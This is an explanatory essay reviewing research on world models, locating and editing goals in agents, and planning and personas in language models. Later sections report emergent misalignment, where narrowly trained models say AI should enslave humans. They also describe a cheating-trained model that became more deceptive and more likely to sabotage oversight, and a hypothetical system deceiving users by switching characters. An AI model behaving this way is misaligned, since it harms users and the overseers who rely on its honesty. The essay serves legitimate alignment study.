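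One of their test environments is a line of positions. A sequence of steps left (L) or right (R), or pauses (–), determines where a walker ends up. Starting from position 1, both R and RRL lead to position 2, while RR and R–R lead to position 3. For each new task, the researchers give every position a random label, 0 or 1, and train a copy of the network on a few labelled sequences. Suppose four copies make these predictions for sequences they weren't trained on:

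| Task | R (position 2) | RRL (position 2) | RR (position 3) | R–R (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first measure, R-IB, is how often pairs of sequences with the same state get the same prediction. Each task has two such pairs, and 6 of the 8 match, so R-IB is 0.75. The second, D-IB, is how often pairs with different states get different predictions. Each task has four such pairs, and 8 of the 16 differ, so D-IB is 0.5. The test needs both measures because a network that always predicted 1 would score perfectly on R-IB and zero on D-IB.

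Random labels give two positions the same answer half the time, so even a perfect network would average only 0.5 on D-IB. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. With five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both networks had made only legal moves in their original task.

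A transformer trained to predict Othello moves, then trained on a set of small tasks, scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. A transformer that started from random weights and trained on the same tasks scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore gave no advantage on either measure.

The trained networks seem to have grouped boards by which moves are legal. They were more likely to give two different boards the same answer if those boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained networks to output the board itself, the networks often produced a board that was wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. This fits their original training, which rewarded them only for predicting moves.

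### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to see whether learning to predict orbits would also give it something like Newton's law of gravitation. Kepler had described orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that also accounts for many other phenomena.

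The network predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers then trained it to output the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the right answer for 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger experiment, they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The correct law is

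F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and another involved the sine of the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had separate rules for different slices of the data. The odd formulas are weak evidence for this, because a program fitting a formula to poor predictions will probably find a different one in each sample. The formulas confirm that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but they don't show that the network contains five separate laws.

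Asking for the strength of the force is also a problem because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so a network that sees only positions has little chance of working out that mass. But this can't explain all the failures. The network failed in the test on our solar system, where the researchers rescaled the forces for each planet so that its mass didn't matter. It also failed when they trained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal how the masses compare.

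*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. Neighbouring intervals started with unrelated random vectors, so the network had to learn which ones were close together, and it did so only roughly. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from the trained vectors had an R² of 0.86, which makes it hard to calculate a distance and harder still to calculate a force.

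Using fewer intervals helped, and so did giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. With ordinary numbers, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, but adding noise to the training inputs largely solved this. Networks trained on ordinary numbers with added noise predicted orbits better than those that used intervals.

They still didn't become Newtonian by default. With the previous 100 positions available, the network's activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues let it see only two positions, the pattern reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The reason is that two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws over a short time step Δt:

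next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is proportional to the force, while one given 100 can fit an ellipse and continue along it. The longer history also gave more accurate predictions, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would choose the network that relies on ellipses.

This is good evidence that training choices affect which regularities a network represents, but it only partly answers Vafa and colleagues. By the equation above, the force is roughly a fixed combination of the two inputs and the correct output, so a linear probe will tend to read the force easily from any network that predicts well from two positions. Liu and colleagues relied on such probes and didn't test whether the two-position network learns new tasks about forces more easily. Their simulations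 were also simpler, with one planet at a time and a sun of fixed mass.

The Keplerian network has a model of the world too, since the orbits are ellipses. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the inductive bias probe can only compare a network with a world model that the researchers choose in advance. A low score for Newton's laws therefore does not show what the network has learned instead.

### Represented, used and reused

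People who say that a network "has a world model" may mean that it represents the state, that it uses the state to choose its outputs, or that the state guides what it learns next. Each claim needs its own test, because a network can pass one and fail the next. The one-layer Othello networks represented the board but did not use it in the way the edits were designed to detect. The eight-layer network used it, but Othello training did not help Vafa and colleagues' transformer learn new facts about boards.

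The last two results are compatible, though they come from different transformers. A network's activations can encode other information besides the board, such as the order of the moves. If two games reach the same board through different sequences of moves, the parts of the network that choose moves may ignore the difference, while training on a new task may lead the network to use it, because a few labelled examples don't determine which features are relevant. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that tracks which features the new training uses.

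Whether an agent can reuse its world model matters most when its task changes. Suppose developers retrain the maze agent to collect a key instead of reaching the reward. If the new training builds on the agent's map of the walls, a few examples should be enough for it to find keys throughout the maze. If the agent instead learns new habits for particular corridors, it may find keys near the places used in training but get lost elsewhere. Editing the map before retraining would show whether the agent used it for the old task, but developers would have to retrain the agent to find out whether the map carries over to the new one.

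## Can an agent's goal be found inside it and changed?

Developers usually give an agent a new task by retraining it. If the agent's goal is stored separately, they could overwrite it instead and leave the agent's map and planner unchanged. Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) and called it "Just Retarget the Search". Developers would find the process that searches for plans and the agent's internal concept of whatever they want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. They would then rewire the search to aim at that concept.

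The proposal needs two assumptions:

- Natural abstractions: the agent's internal concepts resemble the ones people use, so developers can express the goal they want in the agent's own terms.
- Retargetable search: the agent plans with a general search process, and developers can change its target without rebuilding everything else.

If both hold, retargeting solves the inner alignment problem, which is that a trained system may pursue something other than the goal its developers chose. Developers would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth would not trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that developers would have to redirect the search repeatedly as it forms during training.

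A planner that calls itself to solve subproblems has many targets at once. Wentworth would change only the outermost target and let the agent keep setting its own subgoals.

Shah objected that other safety methods still help when researchers only partly understand a network. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and one could point out that the other's neurons for dangerous pathogens are active. Retargeting can't use such partial knowledge, and it fails completely if the search isn't separate from the rest of the network, because developers then have nothing to redirect. Wentworth had already argued that many other schemes would also work less well if his assumptions were false, and that a system without a retargetable search might not be dangerous. The latter claim is doubtful if Carlsmith is right that messy agents can be competent.

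Another commenter pointed out that even a successful edit could make the agent much less skilled. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, searches through possible moves using heuristics and endgame tables made for winning. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, most of that knowledge would be useless. An experiment on retargeting therefore has to measure both whether the agent pursues its new target and how well it does so.

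### Cheese or corner

The best-known attempt to find a goal inside an agent was made on a maze-solving network with 3.5 million parameters, which Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent often walks to the top right anyway. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its developers didn't intend.

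Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent comes to a fork between the cheese and the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese if it was close to the fork in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. If the agent planned by comparing routes, only walking distance should matter. Straight-line distance would matter more if the sight of nearby cheese triggered the behaviour.

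Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues, much as shard theory would predict. Their three distances leave many of the agent's choices unexplained, but make it unlikely that the agent chooses at random.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid out like the maze. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that are active where the cheese is. They tested the 11 channels in 200 mazes by replacing their activations with those from other mazes. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carry other information.

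The researchers then set a single activation in one of these channels, out of 32,768 in the layer, to a large positive value. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but the edit worked poorly for squares far from the path to the top-right corner.

To measure how well the edits steered the agent, the researchers removed the cheese, aimed the agent at every square in turn and averaged its probability of taking each step on the direct route. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. An agent that takes each correct step with probability 0.65 has about a 1% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

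Mini and colleagues also calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They calculated a similar vector for the top-right corner. Adding it attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. These results suggest that the vectors don't simply control how strongly the agent pursues each target, because then both adding and subtracting them should work.

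It is also unclear whether any of these edits changes the agent's goal. An agent that seeks cheese would go to the wrong square if it were given a false location for the cheese. Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as preventing the network from detecting cheese at that spot. The edits may therefore change the agent's representation of the maze rather than its goal. A clearer change of goal would make the agent walk past cheese it still detects to reach another object.

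### One set of channels for four targets

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, extends this work to a game called Heist. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The researchers put these four items in the arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks, where the agent could go straight to any of them. It still went for the blue key first 93% of the time.

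In this network, the same channels respond to all four items at different levels, so it has no counterpart to the cheese channels. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, the agent went for the green key first 94% of the time and still navigated well. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key, but only 52% of the time. It was hard to predict which number would lead to which item.

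These activations probably record the agent's progress. In one channel they are strongly negative over parts of the maze where the agent still has something to collect, and they rise towards zero as it collects each item. Raising all of them makes the network's state resemble a later stage of the game, when the agent already has the blue key. If so, the edit changes the agent's record of what it has done but not its preferred order of collecting items. This doesn't explain why lowering the activations leads the agent to the red key.

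When the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the maze, the agent went to the fourth arm every time. Setting activations to zero gives better evidence than adding a constant, because zero is within their normal range. In mazes with shuffled items, the agent avoided an arm whose activations were set to zero, whichever item was in it. The channels seem to mark places still worth visiting, and so to combine a goal and a map. A developer could use them to keep the agent out of an area, but not to make it value red keys more than blue ones.

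### Changing the weights

An agent's goal might be in its weights instead of its activations. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) tested both possibilities on a transformer with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent earns rewards for many achievements, some of which depend on others. For example, it needs wood to make a crafting table and a crafting table to make a pickaxe. The game should therefore favour an agent that can use one planner for many subgoals.

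The author trained linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation. For example, if the agent has no wood and is standing beside a tree, the observation is enough to predict that it will probably gather wood next. Steering the agent with the probes' directions didn't work.

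The author takes this to mean the agent does not represent explicit goals. The probe results alone can't show that, because probes could read a goal that is obvious from the observation equally well from both. The failed steering is better evidence, though it rules out only the directions these probes found.

In the second approach, the author retrained copies of the agent on 12 narrower rewards, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water, with a heavy penalty on changing the weights. The author then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the network) was enough to make the original agent do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy.

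Retraining on the same reward with different random seeds changed many of the same weights, and so did retraining on similar tasks, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons. When the author moved the weights for two rewards at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

This is a more convincing change of objective than the maze edits, because the agent pursues a different kind of outcome while perceiving its surroundings accurately. But the new weights were trained on the new reward, so the experiment shows that a small change to the network is enough to redirect the agent, without showing that those weights previously held a goal. The author thinks the new weights strengthen reflexes, such as approaching coal when it is in view. Each objective also had its own set of weights, and all the objectives were useful in the ordinary game. There was no single set of weights that could be given an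 arbitrary goal.

Training might encourage such a set. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes an earlier project that trained an agent with two alternating rewards, one for picking up a blue key and one for picking up a purple key. The agent moved around a four-by-four grid with three keys and an obstacle, and the reward switched after every 15 rounds of experience. At first, the agent couldn't learn either task in 15 rounds. Later, with all ten random seeds, it succeeded at most attempts by the end of each phase.

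The author suggests that the network keeps a shared set of skills and changes a modular representation of the goal. The network must keep something, since it relearns each task much faster than it first learned it. But a tangled network could also relearn quickly, because recognising keys and avoiding the obstacle are useful for both rewards. The informal replication of Kashtan and Alon's experiment raised the same doubt about alternating goals. At the time of writing, the author had not located or edited a goal in the network.

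### A language model with a map and a distraction

Developers can usually change a language model's goal by changing its instructions. It is harder to find out whether the model pursues that goal and whether anything else influences its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues studied this by asking GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square on grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time.

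On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Walls made more difference than size. All the model's moves were optimal on open grids, but only 66.6% were optimal in mazes with a single route. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model responds to the task itself and not to quirks of the layout.

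When the model needed a key to open a door in its way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another set of grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned from games to associate keys with progress, and that the instruction doesn't fully suppress this association.

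Their probes also recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations. If this map is the model's own representation of the grid, it should explain the model's moves better than the real grid does. At first, an average of only 82.5% of the moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the real grid. The researchers attribute this to blurring, because the probe often gives high probabilities to several squares near the true goal. When they allowed for three or more possible positions of the model and the goal, the decoded maps explained the moves better than the real grid did. But allowing more positions makes more moves count as optimal whatever the model represents, so this is weak evidence that the model uses the decoded map.

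They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned in text and 66.5% afterwards. It predicted the first five moves together better from the activations before reasoning, getting all five right 7.3% of the time. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell after reasoning, from 75% to 60%. Reasoning therefore seems to make the activations represent more about the next step and less about the wider layout. Random guessing would get all five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but a decoder using just the general direction of the goal would also do better than that. Given this and the weak patching results, the evidence for a usable plan is much weaker than for the Sokoban agent.

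### Choosing the worse action

A model might also have the information it needs to pursue its goal but not act on it. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. In one task, a model had to cross a five-by-five grid. It could see only the neighbouring squares, but the prompt listed everything it had seen so far. The models often went back and forth between the same squares. The smaller Qwen model did so in 81.2% of its attempts and reached the goal in only 12.6%.

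The researchers wanted to know whether the models represented how good each move was. They defined the value of a move as

V(s, a) = −d(s′, g),

where s′ is the square that move a leads to from situation s, and d is the shortest distance from there to the goal g on the part of the map the model has seen. They trained a linear probe to read the values of all four moves from the model's activations before it wrote anything. In a second task, on a simulated shopping site called WebShop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times and averaging its final reward. The WebShop probe predicted which of two products was better, with about 80% accuracy.

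| Model | Task | Model wrong, probe right | Model right, probe wrong | Result before → after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grid | 58.3% | 1.8% | 14% → 30% success |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Grid | 37.5% | 0.1% | 58% → 64% success |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Grid | 34.2% | 0.2% | 59% → 68% success |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 43.9% | 8.3% | 0.473 → 0.501 reward |
| GPT-OSS-20B | WebShop | 39.8% | 12.7% | 0.417 → 0.458 reward |
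| Qwen2.5-32B | WebShop | 39.8% | 9.5% | 0.358 → 0.452 reward |

Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation. The researchers trained the probe on the right answers for 1,200 maps, so it might combine facts about the walls and the goal that the model never combines itself. But the probe also did well where a wall forces a detour, which an estimate based only on the goal's position gets wrong. The activations must therefore contain fairly detailed information about distances, whether or not the model uses it to rank its options.

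Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the models' choices. A good probe can make a poor steering vector. For example, suppose two activations are a₁ = v + n and a₂ = n, where v is the value of a move and n is something unrelated. A probe can read v as a₁ − a₂, so its direction is (1, −1). But when v rises in normal use, only a₁ changes. Pushing along the probe's direction also lowers a₂, which would affect the rest of the network like a change in n.

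The researchers' alternative, Natural Value Transport, learns how the activations normally change when values change. In the grid task, they compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one square was free or blocked, and fitted a matrix B so that

Δh ≈ BΔv,

where Δv is the change in the decoded distances for the four moves and Δh is the change in activations. To steer the model towards a better move, they added a multiple of Bδv to its activations, where δv is the change they wanted. This influenced choices more consistently, especially in later layers, than random directions or a version with scrambled values.

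In the final experiment, the probe chose the better action and the learned vector pushed the model towards it. Results improved for every model, as the table shows. The grid results come from only 100 maps, so the gain for GPT-OSS-20B is six more successes. The controller also replaced moves into known walls with the best valid move, which could explain part of the improvement.

A blocked square changes the model's representation of the grid as well as the values of its moves, so the learned vector may work partly by making the model act as if there were a wall. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs of prompts don't isolate value. They also steered the models only towards the goal in the prompt, so their results suggest a way to make an agent pursue its current goal more reliably, but don't show that the same method could give it a different goal.

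Both studies tested GPT-OSS-20B, but they explain its mistakes differently. Arghal and colleagues attribute many of them to a poor map. Luo and colleagues could read the model's map with about 96% accuracy per square, and attribute the mistakes to the model's failure to use the values. Both explanations could be right, because Luo and colleagues' five-by-five grid is much easier to represent than the other study's maze, which is nine times the size.

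### What a goal looks like and what it refers to

All these experiments are difficult partly because one goal can take many forms. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow the distinction between syntax and semantics from linguistics. The syntax of a goal is the form in which an agent represents it, such as a reward for each state or a logical condition. Its semantics is what that form refers to, which in their main example is a ranking of policies from better to worse.

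The same goal can take different forms. Someone who aims to eat out less and someone who aims to cook at home more may behave much the same, although the second form is easier to plan from. Doubling every reward also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Two agents with the same goal could therefore store different numbers, and a researcher who compared only the numbers would wrongly conclude that their goals differ.

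Conversely, a researcher who studied the cheese network only in training mazes could fully describe the format of its goal without knowing whether the goal refers to the cheese or the corner.

Some goals don't fit some formats at all. Suppose an agent passes two forks, and both turns at the first lead to the same second fork. Its goal is to turn the same way twice. If each turn at each fork has its own reward, the total rewards for the four possible routes satisfy

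LL + RR = LR + RL,

because both sides contain the same four rewards. LL and RR therefore can't both be higher than LR and RL, and no choice of rewards expresses the goal. Abel and Ho describe a general theorem to this effect for rewards that depend only on the current state. A search for a score attached to each state would miss such a goal, even in an agent that pursued it perfectly.

The distinction also matters for combining goals. A rat might take one route to collect a large cheese and a small blue one, and another to collect the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might take it straight to the large cheese and past both small ones. If the rat combined the goals first and then planned, it would collect all three. The Craftax agent mostly pursued two objectives at once after receiving both sets of weights, but a mixture of two sets of reflexes could also produce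 that result. To tell whether its goals had combined, researchers would need to test it where mixing the behaviours fails but planning for both goals works.

### What counts as finding a goal?

A researcher who has found an agent's goal should be able to read it, use it to predict what the agent will do in new situations, and replace it without damaging the agent's skills.

The cheese channels encode the cheese's location even in mazes where the agent goes to the corner, so they can't be used to tell which target it is pursuing. A representation of its current goal would have to differ between when the agent pursues the cheese and when it pursues the corner.

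For prediction, behaviour alone sets a fairly high standard. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black diamond. Most of the agents trained on one target and then on a second. The researchers then gave every agent a choice between two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and tested whether a single score for each object could summarise its choices:

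P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score B − score A)).

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7% of the rest. The agents were therefore quite consistent in situations they had not been trained for, although this doesn't show that the scores exist anywhere in the network.

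Brown and Young also found that an agent's preferences depended on its whole training history. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and attraction to features of the first target often survived training on the second. When both targets were red, the attraction to red grew stronger and the agent learned much less about the new shape, presumably because it could already reach the reward by heading for red. Reversing the order of the targets could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

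They could predict such effects by simulating training on a few numbers that stand for how the agent values different features. The simulation adjusts these numbers to increase

J = p + τh(p),

where p is the predicted probability of reaching the training target, h(p) measures uncertainty and is highest when p is one half, and τ allows for imperfect learning. This method needs only the training history. A goal that researchers locate inside an agent should predict its choices in new situations at least as well, or looking inside has added little.

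An agent whose goal has been replaced should pursue the new target about as well as an agent trained for it, as the Craftax agent did. But the Craftax agent's new weights came from training on that target. A more demanding test, proposed in the key-collecting project, is to edit the agent to collect yellow keys when it has only been trained to collect blue and purple ones. Researchers would have to understand how the network encodes its target well enough to write a new one, and the agent's existing skills would have to work for a target that had never been its main objective in training.

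## How do language models come to act like agents?

Unlike the maze agents, a language model can take on a new goal whenever a user gives it a new instruction, probably because of the order in which it learns. A maze agent learns to navigate and to seek the reward at the same time, whereas a language model first learns to predict text written by a huge number of people with different goals. Developers then train it to act as one assistant and to complete tasks.

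Predicting text well often requires a model of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a story the model helped to write, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this, the model has to keep track of what each character wants and knows.

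A pretrained model, or base model, can already work as a simple assistant if its input looks like a conversation with a helpful one. Post-training, which covers all the later stages, makes this behaviour reliable. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to discover useful behaviour from scratch, as it does in a game agent. There are three main accounts of where the resulting agency comes from:

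- **Character:** post-training selects and refines a character that the model learned to imitate in pretraining, and the assistant's goals are that character's goals.
- **New machinery:** reinforcement learning builds new mechanisms for pursuing goals, as it did in the Sokoban agent.
- **Timing:** reinforcement learning mostly teaches the model when to use skills it already has.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

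A language model writes one token at a time, but it can prepare for a later one. Anthropic researchers showed this in Claude 3.5 Haiku in a 2025 analysis published in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

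When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

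In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for this kind of planning. The model must have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write that word (forward planning), and the representation must also influence the words that come before that word (backward planning). For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an", not "a".

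Of the five Qwen3 models whose internals were studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" when it was needed. Setting its features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying those features by five made "an" more likely where a model had got it wrong. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but did little backward planning.

Other models can represent a rhyme at the line break without using it there. Ma and Rui (2026) studied Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters in *Where's the Plan?*. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme well at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model switched to the new rhyme, in 63% of samples at the best layer. The other models kept relying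 on the last word of the first line.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports both forward and backward planning in 23 open models, some with only a billion parameters. The two studies may be compatible, because a model can prepare for a rhyme using information stored at the last word of the first line, without moving that information to the line break. These plans show that a text predictor can prepare for a later word, but they cover only a single line of verse, whereas an agent that repairs software has to keep a goal through hundreds of actions.

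### A character from pretraining

According to Marks and colleagues, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each post-training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If an example contains an answer that a careless or malicious person would give, training on it makes the Assistant more like that person.

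This would explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave much more widely. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The trained model also said that AI should enslave humans, although its training examples were only about code. It gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model, according to Nature Asia's summary of the study (2026).

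On the character account, someone who slips security holes into other people's code is probably malicious, so training a model to do this strengthens malicious traits in general. The account also predicts that the effect will disappear if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, since providing it is then no sign of malice. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened. The training answers were essentially the same in both cases, so the code itself can't be causing the wider misalignment.

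In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for this change of character inside GPT-4o. They trained copies of the model on 6,000 examples of bad advice about a single subject, such as health or car repairs. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to find the 1,000 whose activations had risen most, and tested each by steering the model with it.

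One latent, called the "toxic persona" latent, controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models' activations suppressed them. In pretraining text, the same latent is active on quotes from morally questionable characters. The training therefore seems to have strengthened something the model already represented.

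Rewarding OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for bad advice also produced broad misalignment, and the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. Reward is a single number that carries little information about which character to adopt, so this one was probably easy to reach through training. But when Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight without becoming broadly misaligned. Such cheating is more likely than deliberately bad advice to occur in an agent's ordinary training, so real agents' characters may change more narrowly than the best-known experiments suggest.

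In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Researchers can also calculate a direction for a character trait, much as Mini and colleagues calculated the maze agent's cheese vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers can use these directions, called persona vectors, to monitor and control a model's character. Marks and colleagues cite work that used such vectors to control evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They also describe an "Assistant Axis", a direction that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The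 same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. This is good evidence that post-training builds on characters from pretraining, because developers had not yet trained those models to be assistants.

Researchers still disagree about what explains emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that the misalignment spreads most to prompts that resemble the training data. In 12 settings, the further a prompt's activations were from those of the training data, the less misaligned the answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This makes the spread look like ordinary generalisation, but persona features could still determine what form the misalignment takes, even if similarity determines where it appears.

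The effect may also be fragile. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that recovery was similarly quick, but largely because the training answers differed in length. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The study also found only weak evidence of stable internal signs of the change.

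### Preferences outside the character

Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. In what they call the operating-system view, the model has no goals of its own and runs the character much as a computer runs a program. In the opposite view, the model has alien goals and uses the character as a mask.

A model could also have a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth as far as he knows, so someone who studied only the characters would miss that the system as a whole was deceiving its users.

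Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour without any characters to draw on, since game-playing networks learn it from random starting weights. Marks and colleagues think it is less likely to build an agent from scratch in a language model, because adapting an existing character is easier. Their argument depends on the training tasks being ones a human-like character could plausibly do, so it would be weaker for a model trained to run hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings.

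Their most interesting evidence for something beyond the character is a coin-flip test. A user writes that the assistant will get one task if the coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. One task is a harmless problem about dice, and the other is to work out how to poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result, and the model has to continue the user's message.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads", the harmless option, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference held across 50 versions with different tasks, including some where tails was the harmless option. The base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%. Post-training had therefore made the model favour results that the Assistant would prefer, even when it wasn't writing as the Assistant.

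This counts against the idea that a post-trained model is still a neutral predictor. But the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, which would not require a separate agent. The test also involves only one word. Better evidence of separate goals would be the model taking several steps towards a result that the Assistant had no reason to want.

Comparisons of features before and after post-training also find some new features, but not many. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, and such features often concern refusals or the format of the dialogue. They warn that current tools may interpret reused features more easily than new ones, which would cause these comparisons to underestimate how much post-training adds.

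### Learning when to use a skill

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the timing account by trying to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. A reasoning model, which they call a thinking model, works through a problem in text before answering. They built a hybrid in three steps:

1. They trained a small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's sentences and sorted them into between 5 and 15 categories, for steps such as checking a result or going back to try another approach.
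2. For each category, they trained a vector that makes the base model take that kind of step.
3. They let the base model solve problems while the reasoning model followed the text. Wherever the two models would have written different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

The score is the proportion of the reasoning model's advantage that the hybrid recovers:

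recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base).

With a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, the base model scored 69.5% on a set of school maths problems, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%, so the hybrid closed about 94% of the gap between the other two. On harder problems the scores were 61.1%, 81.8% and 95.8%, and the hybrid closed about 60% of the gap.

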